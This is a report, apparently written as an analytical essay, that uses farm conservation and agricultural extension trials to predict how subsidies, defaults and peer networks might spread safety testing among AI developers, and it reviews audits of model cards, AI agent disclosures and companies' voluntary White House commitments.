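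Simple outreach may help more than persuasion. For *Conservation outreach that acknowledges human contributions to climate change*, Ferraro, Fooks and colleagues (2021) sent mailings about soil conservation to 9,855 producers. Some mailings invited producers to visit a website, and others let them choose between the website and an online seminar. Producers given the choice visited the website less, even though they also had to use it to register for the seminar. The researchers could not observe whether anyone changed their farming afterwards.

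Defaults, the options that apply unless someone changes them, can affect what people choose. In *Informational nudges in conservation auctions*, Wallander, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on defaults with 701 past participants in the Conservation Reserve Program. The default increased the share who chose the best conservation practice by 13 percentage points. Because the experiment included only past participants, the result is weak evidence about farmers who had never considered the programme.

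Making a practice easier does not always lead people to adopt it. Many American landowners rent out their fields, and a lease can require the tenant to protect the soil. In *Using a randomized controlled trial to develop conservation strategies on rented farmlands*, Weigel, Harden and colleagues offered ready-to-use lease wording and a payment in a trial with 2,225 such landowners and found no detectable effect. Take-up was about a tenth of what a survey had predicted, which is another reason to distrust stated intentions.

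### Paying for what farmers would have done anyway

In the first season of the Kenyan fertiliser programme, 31 per cent of the farmers who received the offer bought fertiliser through the programme, but use rose by only 11 percentage points. Most of the buyers would have used fertiliser anyway or did not put what they bought on that season's maize.

Conservation programmes seldom assign payments at random, so economists often use matching to estimate additionality, meaning how much adoption the payments caused. They compare each paid farmer with unpaid farmers who have similar land, farm size and other characteristics that affect adoption. The share of these matched farmers who use the practice is an estimate of the share of paid farmers who would have used it without payment.

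For example, suppose a programme pays 100 farmers $3,000 each to adopt a practice, and 40 per cent of the matched farmers use it without being paid. The estimated additionality is 60 per cent, so the programme has spent $300,000 on 60 extra adopters. Each extra adopter cost $5,000, the payment divided by the additionality ($3,000 ÷ 0.6).

Estimates of additionality vary greatly between practices. Choices' *Behavioral Science Advisory Boards Could Strengthen USDA's Conservation Program Amid Unprecedented Spending* summarises three studies. The last column below applies their estimates to the same hypothetical $3,000 payment.

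| Practice | Study and place | Additionality | Cost per extra adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover crops | Fleming, Lichtenberg and Newburn (2018), Maryland | Up to 98% | $3,061 |
| Filter strips | Mezzatesta, Newburn and Woodward (2013), Ohio | 89% | $3,371 |
| Conservation tillage | Claassen, Duquette and Smith (2018), United States | 47% | $6,383 |
| Conservation tillage | Mezzatesta, Newburn and Woodward (2013), Ohio | 19% | $15,789 |

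A filter strip is a band of grass that catches runoff at the edge of a field. It uses up land and brings the farmer little in return, so few farmers would plant one unpaid. Conservation tillage, which means ploughing less or not at all, is profitable for many farmers, so payments for it often go to people who had already decided to do it. The gap between the Ohio and national estimates suggests that the additionality of a practice can vary.

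Matching can account only for characteristics that researchers have measured. If the farmers who sign up care more about soil than their matched counterparts, more of them would have adopted without payment, and the study will overstate additionality. The study may also understate it if unpaid farmers copy their paid neighbours. Random assignment solves the first problem but not the second.

### When the payments stop

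Farmers often drop a practice that costs them money every year once payments for it end. Agri Marketing's *USDA Reports on What Happens to Land Exiting CRP* covers 7.6 million acres whose Conservation Reserve contracts expired between 2013 and 2016. Owners re-enrolled about 36 per cent of the land. Of the 4.9 million acres that left the programme, nearly 80 per cent went into some kind of crop production.

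The timing probably increased these losses. *The fate of land in expiring Conservation Reserve Program contracts, 2013-16* reports that crop prices were fairly high for part of the period and that opportunities to re-enrol were limited. Some owners who went back to farming might have preferred to stay in the programme.

Retiring a field means giving up a whole crop, so these figures do not apply directly to cover crops, which leave the main crop in place. But cover crops also cost money every year. If additionality in Maryland was as high as 98 per cent, almost none of the paid farmers would have planted them without the subsidy. When it ends, they will have the same reason not to plant as before, unless experience has convinced them that cover crops pay or has made them cheaper to manage. High additionality therefore shows that a payment is working, but also that farmers may drop the practice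 when the payment ends.

### Subsidised tests, ready-made tools and help before a release

Deng and colleagues found few controlled experiments in the research they reviewed on AI developers, but the farm trials suggest what further experiments might find.

Subsidies for testing should have the most lasting effect on developers who have never run a proper evaluation and who find that it catches faults their customers would have noticed. Like the Mozambican farmers, they would learn that the practice is profitable. A developer that already knows testing costs more than it brings in, like the invented start-up, would probably stop when the subsidy ended. A funder could check this by awarding grants by lottery. If learning matters, the winners should still be testing more of their new releases than the losers a year after the grants end, and the gap should be largest among firms that were new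 to testing.

Additionality should be lowest for tests that developers already have a commercial reason to run, such as checking whether a customer-service agent gives correct answers, and higher for tests that mainly protect strangers, such as checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A $20,000 grant would cost about $105,000 per extra test at the 19 per cent additionality estimated for conservation tillage in Ohio, and about $22,500 at the 89 per cent estimated for filter strips. A grant that covered only part of the cost might also go unused, as many of the Mozambican vouchers did, if small firms could not pay the rest.

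Ready-made tools will probably have less effect than hoped if developers have to look for them. The lease trial suggests that a free template does little for someone who was not planning to use one. A website that hosts models could instead open a partly completed model card by default whenever someone uploads a model, and let the developer delete it. This would probably produce more cards than offering the same template as a download, but some developers would leave the standard wording unchanged, so researchers would have to check whether the cards described the models accurately.

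The best time to offer help is probably when a developer is planning a release and still has money and staff to commit. By launch week, the budget may be gone, and any fault found in testing will delay the release. If the Kenyan result carries over, having an adviser book an evaluation at full price during planning should work about as well as offering one at half price just before launch. It may not carry over, because a company with a budget and a schedule may be better than a household at setting money aside. But it would be easy to assign developers to the two offers at random, and the results could show whether a public body needs to pay for tests or only arrange them earlier.

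Reminders should work mainly for developers who have followed a practice before. A hosting website could remind developers to update a model's card when they upload a new version. If developers respond as farmers did to the Conservation Reserve letters, the reminder would lead more of those who wrote a card for the last version to update it, but few who had never written one would start.

Some developers will refuse all of these offers for good reason. A firm whose model only sorts photographs of machine parts would learn nothing from a cyberattack test. Others may have a lot to gain from a suitable test but no easy way to get one, like Suri's farmers who lived far from a seed seller. This might be true of a company that transcribes medical consultations in a language with few test recordings. A public body could help that company more by paying for recordings in that language than by subsidising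 an evaluation in English.

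## Farm trials on advisers and neighbours

Payments and reminders can go straight to a farmer, but advice usually passes through other people. Public agencies can't afford to teach every farmer in person, so most teach a few and expect them to teach the rest. Economists have tested this approach in several African countries by randomly choosing which farmers an agency trained, or how it trained them, and then checking what other farmers did.

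### How advice travels from the research station

Usually, scientists at a research station develop a practice and explain it to extension agents. The agents teach it to contact farmers (also called lead farmers), often only one in each village. A contact farmer tries the practice on a plot that others can visit and is expected to teach anyone who is interested.

Advice often fails to reach farmers because extension agents are overstretched and poorly supported. *Grounding AI in practice* (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju) reports that the recommended ratio is one extension agent to about 500 farmers, but in many countries it is closer to one to 5,000. Salaries take up most of the budget, which leaves little for visits, and agents receive little or no further training after they start work. Farmers may also hear conflicting advice from radio programmes, charities and agrochemical companies.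 In Malawi, many agents are responsible for 30 to 50 villages or more (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2020, *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*). A 2006–07 farm census found that only 18 per cent of Malawian farmers took part in any extension activity.

Advice can also fail to spread because contact farmers give up time to teach and usually get nothing for it. Neighbours may not ask for advice, or may understand it and decide that the practice is not worth the work.

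### Better training for contact farmers

A trial in Mozambique separated these two weak points. It was part of a programme that promoted ways of protecting the soil in the Zambezi valley from 2010 to 2013. Contact farmers received training, tools and equipment to turn one of their plots into a demonstration plot (Mogues, Mueller and Kondylis, 2019, *Cost-effectiveness of community-based gendered advisory services to farmers*).

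*Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) compared two ways of training contact farmers. Every village had a contact farmer and access to the same extension agents. In randomly chosen villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course, so they didn't have to rely on an overstretched agent to explain the practices. Many more of these contact farmers adopted the practices, but this had little effect on other farmers.

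However, an earlier working paper on the trial, also called *Seeing is Believing?*, reports that other men did take up the one technique they thought would save labour, with an effect size of 75 per cent. They had evidently heard about that technique. Perhaps they had also heard about the other techniques and decided they weren't worth the effort, as Pannell's account of relative advantage would predict. Adjognon, Nguyen Huy and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture*, instead blame the contact farmers' reluctance to share what they knew. Both explanations could be true, since a contact farmer might only bother to mention a technique that saves work.

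Mozambique's result is not universal. Adjognon and colleagues cite a rice-growing programme in Côte d'Ivoire in which trained farmers did pass their knowledge on.

### Why neighbours behave alike

Without a trial, it is hard to tell whether farmers learn from each other. If two neighbours start using fertiliser in the same year, one may have copied the other. But they also farm the same soil and face the same prices, and a local shop may have just started selling fertiliser. Learning between friends is even harder to detect, because people tend to choose friends who resemble them. Two cautious friends may both avoid a new crop without discussing it. A survey that finds similar behaviour among neighbours or friends is therefore weak evidence of a peer effect.

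Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, avoided much of this problem in Ghana. Farmers in part of the Eastern Region had long grown maize and cassava for city markets, and some were switching to pineapples for export to Europe. Pineapples needed chemicals that the farmers had not used before, so they had to learn how much fertiliser to apply.

The researchers asked farmers whom they talked to, instead of assuming that they learned from whoever lived nearby. They then looked for contacts whose harvests had been surprisingly profitable. A grower who learns from her contacts should use more fertiliser after one of them uses much more than she did and makes an unexpectedly high profit. She should cut back if the successful contact used less than she did. A change in the price of fertiliser would push both growers the same way, so it would not explain why she moved towards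 whichever contact had just done well.

Growers shifted their practices towards those of their successful contacts, and newcomers to pineapples responded most. The pattern held after Conley and Udry accounted for other likely explanations, including shared growing conditions, credit arrangements, clan and religion. When they applied the same method to a crop that farmers already knew how to grow, they found no sign of learning from others. This strengthens the case for learning in pineapples, because a hidden similarity between friends would probably have shown up in both crops. Still, nobody assigned these farmers their contacts at random, so the evidence is weaker than a good trial would provide.

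The Ghanaian growers copied what had succeeded for others, rather than whatever most others were doing. A farmer who knows that 40 neighbours have adopted a practice still knows little about whether it was profitable. This may be why adding the number of local participants to the Conservation Reserve reminder letters made no difference.

### Who teaches, and whether anyone rewards them

Extension agencies have tended to choose contact farmers who are better educated and better connected than their neighbours. The economist Ariel BenYishay suspected this was a mistake. In *Can social networks lead to more cost effective aid* (Devpolicy, 2013), he explains that other villagers may not see such farmers as comparable to themselves. A practice that works for a farmer with good land and savings may not work for one without them.

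*Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019) describes a trial in 168 Malawian villages that promoted composting and pit planting, the sowing of maize in shallow pits that hold water around the plant. According to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, only about 12 per cent of farmers had heard of pit planting, and 85 per cent of those who did not use it gave lack of information as the main reason.

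The researchers varied who did the teaching. In some villages the government's extension worker taught, in others an educated lead farmer, and in others five "peer farmers" whom a village meeting had picked as fairly typical. Some teachers, again chosen at random, could earn a small reward that depended on results.

Rewards made teachers work harder, and farmers were most persuaded by the teachers whose conditions were most like their own. IPA, the research organisation that ran the fieldwork, reports that peer farmers who could earn a reward had the largest effect on adoption. Similarity was less useful without a reward, perhaps because a typical farmer has little spare time to experiment and teach. Some of the peer farmers' success compared with lead farmers may have come from their number, since a village had five peer farmers, whereas the ministry ordinarily relies on a single lead farmer.

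Having a teacher of the same sex can matter to farmers, as can having one with similar land and income. In the Mozambican programme, some villages got a female contact farmer as well as a male one. An early analysis, *Seeing is Believing?*, found that adding a female contact farmer raised the number of techniques women adopted by 10 per cent, and both men and women named her as someone they had learned from. Mogues and colleagues later found that adding her was worth the extra cost. But Adjognon and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which men were reluctant to ask female contact farmers for information.

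Who gets the reward may not matter much. In Burkina Faso, Adjognon and colleagues worked with a programme that trained contact farmers for four days in nine soil-protecting practices. They offered randomly chosen groups payment for each practice found on the other farmers' land at the end. In some groups the adopting farmer received all the money, and in others the contact farmer got a fifth of it. Payment increased adoption by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and sharing the money with the contact farmer made no detectable difference. Farmers who stood to earn money asked for advice, so the contact farmers did not need a separate reason to offer it.

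### When one adopting neighbour is not enough

A farmer may want to hear from more than one person before taking a risk. Beaman and colleagues use a model of learning to explain why. Suppose a practice costs $100 in labour and earns $130 if it suits the farm, but nothing if it does not. It is worth trying only if the chance that it suits the farm is above 77 per cent (100 ÷ 130). The farmer starts out undecided, at 50 per cent, and knows that each neighbour's verdict is right with probability α. After n favourable verdicts and no unfavourable ones, the farmer puts the chance at

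αⁿ / (αⁿ + (1 − α)ⁿ)

If neighbours are right 70 per cent of the time, one good report raises the farmer's estimate to 70 per cent, and it takes a second, which raises it to 84 per cent, to change the farmer's decision. If neighbours are right 80 per cent of the time, one report is enough, and if they are right less than 65 per cent of the time, even two are not enough. When asking takes some effort, a farmer who knows too few adopters for their answers to change the decision has no reason to ask.

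Whether a practice spreads can depend on how many contacts a farmer needs in order to learn it. In an example adapted from Beaman and colleagues, a village has eight farmers. Farmers 1, 2 and 3 all talk to one another. Farmer 6 talks to 4, 5, 7 and 8. Farmers 4 and 5 also talk to each other, as do 7 and 8. The only link between the two groups is that farmers 3 and 4 talk to each other. An extension agent has time to train two people, and for simplicity everyone who learns the practice uses it.

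| Farmers the agent trains | If others need one adopting contact | If others need two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | All six learn in the first season | Nobody else learns |
| 5 and 8 | 4, 6 and 7 learn in the first season, 3 in the second, 1 and 2 in the third | 6 learns in the first season, 4 and 7 in the second, then the practice stalls |

Training farmers 1 and 6 is ideal if farmers need only one contact who has adopted the practice, because each covers a different part of the village. If farmers need two such contacts, the practice doesn't spread at all, because nobody talks to both 1 and 6. Training farmers 5 and 8 works better in that case, because both talk to farmer 6, but the practice still never reaches the other group, where farmer 3 knows only one adopter.

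This village has 28 possible pairs of farmers. If one contact is enough, 19 pairs inform everyone within two seasons, so an agent would not need to choose very carefully. If farmers need two contacts, 11 pairs persuade nobody, and no pair persuades more than three of the other six farmers.

### Choosing the first adopters from a map

Beaman and colleagues tested this in 200 Malawian villages, again with pit planting. Only nine of 4,004 farmers had used it the year before, although it raised maize yields by an estimated 44 per cent for the trained farmers who adopted it. The researchers asked most households in each village whom they consulted about farming, then simulated how news would spread from every possible pair of farmers. Extension agents trained one pair in each village. In a quarter of the villages, the pair was the best choice if farmers needed one contact to adopt before they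 would, and in another quarter it was the best choice if they needed two. In a third group, the researchers chose the pair by assuming that farmers talked to those with land nearby. In the remaining villages, agents chose the pair themselves, as they normally would.

| How the two farmers were chosen | Villages where anyone else had adopted, second season | Third season |
|---|---|---|
| By the extension agent | 42% | 54% |
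| By location | about 52% | 73% |
| From the map, assuming one contact is enough | about 57% | 73% |
| From the map, assuming farmers need two | about 67% | 85% |

The agents' own choices did worst, even though agents knew things a map could not show, such as who was keen to take part. In nearly half of the villages where agents chose, no other farmer in the sample had adopted the practice after three years.

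The trial is less clear about whether farmers need two contacts. Compared with farmers who knew neither of the trained pair, those who knew both were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt in the second season, and those who knew one were 1.2 points more likely. The two-contact model predicts this pattern, but chance could easily explain the difference between 3.9 and 1.2. Chance could just as easily explain the second-season gap between the two sets of villages that used the map. There is stronger support for the model in villages where pit planting was least familiar. In those villages, pairs chosen on the two-contact assumption produced the most adoption by the third season. Some farmers probably need one contact and others two or more.

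Choosing better first adopters helped pit planting get started, but few farmers adopted it under any of the methods. In the third season, 11 per cent of farmers in the two-contact villages were pit planting, compared with 7.5 per cent in villages where agents had chosen the first adopters, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Mapping who talks to whom across a whole village costs too much for routine use. Location was a poor substitute, because people with many close neighbours tended to have little land and few contacts. Beaman and colleagues simulated a cheaper method in which an agent interviews two farmers at random, asks whom they talk to about farming, and trains two contacts of whichever farmer names more people. This achieved 73 per cent of the adoption that the full map would have. Using about five more interviews to find that farmer's best-connected contacts raised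 the figure to between 84 and 90 per cent. The simulations assume that farmers need two contacts, and nobody had tried the method in real villages.

### Training that did not spread

The most discouraging trial, *Chat Over Coffee?* (Duflo, Keniston and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,594 coffee growers in 27 Rwandan villages who had signed up for a course run by TechnoServe, a charity. The training was far more thorough than three days in a classroom. Groups of about thirty met monthly for most of a year on one member's plot, did the practical work themselves, and came back for six review sessions the next year. The researchers varied the share of applicants who got a place, from a quarter in some villages to three quarters in others.

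Trained farmers scored 1.24 standard deviations higher on knowledge than untrained applicants, a very large gap. They also reported using more of the practices, by 0.32 standard deviations, but when inspectors examined the coffee trees, the difference was only 0.02. A survey alone would have greatly overstated how much the course changed what farmers did.

None of the knowledge reached the untrained farmers, including those who had discussed coffee with a trained farmer before the course began. Untrained farmers with more trained friends used fewer of the practices and less fertiliser, mulch and labour. In villages where three quarters of applicants got places on the course, untrained farmers harvested 27 per cent less coffee than untrained farmers in villages where a quarter did.

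Duflo and colleagues think the course changed who helped whom. Trained farmers made new friends, nearly all from their own training group, and seem to have shared scarce labour and mulch with each other. If so, untrained farmers had less of both, and the course shifted coffee production from untrained to trained farmers without increasing the total. The study covered only 27 villages, so the evidence for this harm is suggestive. The lack of any spread to untrained farmers is better established, and poor teaching is unlikely to explain it.

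Longer contact has worked better elsewhere. *Experimental Evidence on Adoption and Impact of the System of Rice Intensification* (Barrett, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Bangladesh that varied how much training farmers and their neighbours received in a new way of growing rice. More exposure, direct or through others, made farmers more likely to adopt the method and less likely to give it up. Practical Farmers of Iowa is a network whose members share what they have tried. *The adoption of conservation practices in the Corn Belt* reports that 71 per cent of members surveyed credited the network for at least one conservation practice they had adopted. One said that watching other members grow cover crops for years had given him the confidence to try. People who join such a network are probably interested in conservation already, so the 71 per cent overstates what it would do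 for farmers in general.

### Advice from people with something to sell

Many farmers get advice from a company that also sells them chemicals, and such advisers may recommend too many. In Switzerland, Wuepper, Roleff and Finger (2021) surveyed 733 fruit growers dealing with an invasive fruit fly. Growers who took advice from public services were 9 to 10 per cent more likely to use preventive measures such as nets. Those who took it from private services, which had ties to pesticide companies, were 8 to 9 per cent more likely to spray synthetic insecticides. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other farm and farmer characteristics, but growers who prefer spraying may also prefer advisers who recommend it.

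A much larger study in California found no such pattern. The state licenses pest control advisers and records nearly every pesticide application. *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture* (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025) matched advisers to about 592,000 crops grown between 2012 and 2021. Some advisers worked for chemical retailers and earned commission, while others charged farmers a flat fee and sold nothing. Farmers whose advisers earned commission used slightly less pesticide and fewer of the expensive patented products than farmers who paid a fee. Earlier surveys suggested that farmers who rely heavily on pesticides tend to choose the retailers' advisers. That tendency should have made commission look more harmful than it was.

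Advisers and retailers offered the researchers some explanations. Commissions depend on profit, and pesticides bring in little. Advisers also need to keep clients for years, and a farmer who pays for needless spraying may go elsewhere. The only products that the retailers' advisers recommended more often were adjuvants, additives that help a spray stick or spread and have higher profit margins.

Advisers employed by a single farm stood out because their farms used considerably more pesticide against insects and diseases, which can destroy a crop quickly, but not against weeds, which grow too slowly to cause a sudden disaster. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that these advisers fear outbreaks because they could lose their only job if one occurs.

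The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. The Swiss study compared private advisers with public ones and examined which methods farmers used. The Californian study compared two kinds of private adviser, those who charge fees and those who work for retailers, and measured how much farmers sprayed. These two groups may share habits that public advisers would not. Together, the studies suggest that an adviser's employer can affect the advice, but that a sales commission does not reliably make it worse.

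### What the trials predict for AI developers

If a public body wants small AI companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities but can afford to train staff at only a few, the Malawian results suggest picking several companies whose staff know the same people, rather than one company in each city. A founder who hears from only one acquaintance that testing was worthwhile may reasonably doubt it, because one company's experience is a poor guide to another's. Founders should need to hear simple news, such as the existence of a free content filter, from fewer people. Researchers could compare the two plans by randomly assigning one or the other to groups of start-ups that share an investor or an office. If testing spreads equally well from scattered companies, hearing from one contact is enough to persuade a founder.

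Public records of who contributes to whose open-source projects would be a cheap way to map developers' contacts. But they might mislead, as location did in Malawi, because people can work on the same code without asking each other for advice.

The best teacher is probably an engineer from another small company, who would need paid time to do the teaching. A specialist from a frontier developer knows more about testing, but founders may conclude from the specialist's example that testing takes a large budget and a dedicated team. A start-up that teaches a rival may also lose a customer to it, a risk the farmers hardly faced, since a maize grower loses nothing when a neighbour's harvest improves. Teachers will therefore probably share more with companies that sell something different, even if those companies find their experience less relevant.

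A single workshop is unlikely to have much effect on people who don't attend. In Mozambique, three days of training changed what the trainees did, but AI tests go out of date, so even people who attended an AI workshop would need further training. A public body should also check whether the supply of specialists is fixed. If a city has four people who can run a proper evaluation, paying for half its start-ups to hire them could leave the others without an evaluator, much as untrained coffee growers seem to have lost labour to their trained neighbours.

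Practices that others cannot see will be hardest to spread by imitation. The Ghanaian growers changed their practices when a contact did surprisingly well, but a successful safety test produces no surprising result for other developers to notice. Model cards are easier to copy, though only the format may spread, because other developers can see the headings without seeing the work behind them.

Developers could make testing more visible by telling each other about the faults it caught. For example, a company could describe how a test stopped its medical software from inventing a drug dose. This would show other developers both the method and its benefit, much as a surprisingly good harvest does for farmers. Such accounts should persuade more developers to test than a count of how many companies already do.

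## What public records show AI developers doing

AI developers describe some of their safety work in public model cards, technical reports, policies and product documentation. Several research teams have audited these documents against a fixed list of questions. The audits include developers who never answer researchers' emails, and they rely on published documents instead of employees' memories. But they can only count what developers chose to publish.

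### What silence can mean

If a model card reports the results of a test, someone probably ran the test. If the card doesn't mention testing, the developer may have done none, kept the results private, or published them somewhere the auditors did not look. For example, Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not count it because Qwen's model cards and licences do not refer to it. Some practices also don't apply to every developer. A company that only rents models, for instance, has no weights to protect.

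A company's silence about security is especially weak evidence that it lacks security measures, because explaining how it guards its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them. Silence is better evidence that a company lacks safety documentation, since warnings help users only if they can find them.

Documents can also make a developer look better than it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results. Readers can't tell from a framework alone whether a company did what it said it intended to do.

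Audits probably understate the safety work of small developers more than that of large ones, because a firm of five people may test its model and never write up the results, while a large company employs people to write them up.

### Half a million model cards

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and compared the results with a snapshot from October 2022.

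| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 5,546 (17% of cards) | 64,116 (14% of cards) |
| Risk sections with any substance | 4,179 or 5,179 | 9,668 |
| Cards kept after removing duplicate sections | 322 | 2,672 |

One 2022 figure is uncertain because the paper gives the number of risk sections that year as both 5,546 and 4,546.

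About 85 per cent of the 2024 risk sections had no substance. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the default template's prompt for risk information unchanged. Other sections only referred readers to another card. Only 2 per cent of all cards contained substantive information about risks, down from at least 13 per cent in 2022. The share of cards with any risk section fell much less steeply, from 17 to 14 per cent. The share with substantive information fell because the number of cards grew fourteenfold while the number of informative sections only roughly doubled.

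The empty sections also suggest that defaults have limits. Participants in the Conservation Reserve experiment only had to accept a default, but a template supplies little more than headings, and someone who knows the model still has to write the rest. To get more than headings, a hosting website's operators would probably have to fill in some of the facts themselves or help developers find them.

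The 2 per cent figure does not measure how many companies document risks, because Hugging Face also hosts abandoned experiments, slightly altered copies of other people's models, and students' practice models that hardly need a risk section. The search could also have missed warnings under unusual headings. Rao and colleagues suspect that the share of cards with risk sections fell partly because more developers were adapting existing models and reusing their documentation. Copying saves work, and a copied section may accurately describe faults that both models share, but it may be wrong for a model that someone has since fine-tuned.

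The developers who did write about risks mostly wrote about bias and technical faults. Of 37,401 mentions of risk, counting repeats, 44 per cent concerned discrimination or toxic content and 37 per cent concerned failures and limitations. Only 4 per cent concerned malicious use, which accounted for 22 per cent of the cases in the AI Incident Database. The database depends on news reports, but Gao and colleagues also found that developers tested less often for misuse than for bad model behaviour. Many of the warnings were too vague to act on. One developer wrote in a model card that the model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models".

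### The most popular open-weight models

Documentation looks much better for widely used models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75 per cent) had safety-related content. Only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, in which a developer sets out what people may not do with its model.

The rise from 14 to 75 per cent does not mean that developers improved between 2024 and 2026, because the two studies looked at different models and counted different things. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related words, which can appear in disclaimers as well as in test results. They criticise cards that warn of harmful content without saying how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. Some of the 376 would probably not meet the stricter standard that Rao and colleagues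 used.

A model's publisher was a better predictor of its documentation than its popularity was. Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Qwen models tended to contain few. Among the 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many safety terms a card contained. Popularity could still have an effect across Hugging Face as a whole, because all 500 models were already popular.

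If developers write model cards to a house style, the 500 cards represent far fewer than 500 separate decisions. Qwen models made up 19 per cent of the sample, so one decision at Alibaba to add test results to its standard card could improve the documentation of dozens of popular models. Chae and colleagues did not record how many staff each developer had, so their study cannot be used to test the prediction from farm surveys that larger developers document a greater share of their models.

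Counting safety terms is also a poor way to learn which safeguards a developer used. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. They looked for safeguards that users could not easily switch off. Six organisations reported choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI, in its report on gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately fine-tunes the model to do harm. None reported training the model to resist such tampering.

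Casper and colleagues found a similar lack of detail for image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. The reports for two Stability AI models and one from Lightricks, both fairly small companies, mentioned none of the safeguards, and neither did the report from Tencent, a very large company. Black Forest Labs, a start-up, and Alibaba each wrote a few sentences about safety in their training data. Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard missing from a report may still exist, and they excluded separate filters that some developers publish alongside their models. Even so, the reports don't show that the larger companies in this group were more careful.

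### Thirty AI agents

Most companies that build on rented models publish no weights and so have no page on Hugging Face. Some of them appear in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 30 widely used AI agents based on public information available at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight facts about the safety of each product, including whether the developer had published test results or had outsiders test the agent. They found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

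| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications that can use tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

For 25 of the 30 products, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only three products had documented testing by outsiders, and all three came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight points, while the products from Moonshot and Manus had information on one.

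Companies disclosed more about ordinary information security than about AI safety. Twenty-five products had a documented security or compliance standard, such as SOC 2, under which an outside auditor checks how a company protects its customers' data. Fifteen cited an AI safety framework. These counts overstate the difference, because Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework documentation for ten products and do not say how they classified the other five. The closest comparison is between the ten products with no documented safety framework and the five with no documented compliance standard.

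HubSpot, for example, which makes AI agents for businesses, publishes its compliance certifications and had a security company try to break into the product, but gives no methods or results for that test. Customers decide which of the agents' actions need a person's approval. A company like this may be supplying what business customers ask for, since a purchasing department can check a certificate but would struggle to judge a test of how an agent behaves. If so, developers might publish such tests once customers started asking for them.

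Customer demand is only one possible explanation, and Staufer and colleagues did not study what buyers asked for. Companies can buy security audits as a long-established service, but agent tests have no accepted standard, which may be why developers publish fewer of them. Some of HubSpot's compliance claims also concern laws, such as the GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA, rather than voluntary practices.

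A blank entry can also appear when the underlying model has been tested. Nearly all the products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the researchers recorded only what developers had published about the agent itself, so a downstream developer that relied entirely on Anthropic's tests would have blank entries. That reliance is only partly justified, because an agent's risks also depend on which tools it can use and how much it can do without approval.

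Small companies are mostly missing from the index. It included a product only if the product had at least 10,000 web searches or a popular open-source project, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or already prominent in AI governance. The index also excluded products built for a single field, such as law. Well-known companies face more questions from journalists and customers, so they probably publish more than obscure ones, and the true share of blanks across all agents could be higher. But some well-known companies also lacked basic documentation. Four products that could act without supervision had no documented way to stop them, including two from Alibaba and IBM.

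### The White House pledges

A pledge gives auditors a clearer standard, because the company has said what it will do. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models, protect unreleased weights and report on risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, giving a point only where they found evidence. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers before discussing the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, and individual scores ranged from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple.

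OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 per cent, and all six were members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Four of them were start-ups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI), and the rest were Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce.

| Companies | All 30 questions | Without two questions on sharing information | Without four questions on labelling AI content |
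|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members (6) | 74% | 73% | 71% |
| Large non-members (6) | 42% | 43% | 35% |
| Start-ups (4) | 39% | 40% | 31% |

The start-ups scored almost as well as the large companies outside the Forum, mostly because Apple lowered the large companies' average. The other five averaged 47 per cent, which was still much closer to the start-ups than to the Forum's members. Nvidia and Salesforce could easily have afforded the work but scored only 50 per cent each, so company size alone explains little of the difference in scores.

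The paper's text and tables give different scores for Palantir and Scale AI, but only the scores in the tables produce the reported average of 40.7 per cent. Using the scores in the text would lower the start-ups' average by about one point and the large non-members' average by less than two.

The questions on labelling AI-generated content inflated some companies' scores. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the eight companies, out of 16, that produced no audio or images, because they had nothing to label. Leaving those questions out lowers every group's average and slightly widens the gap between Forum members and the rest.

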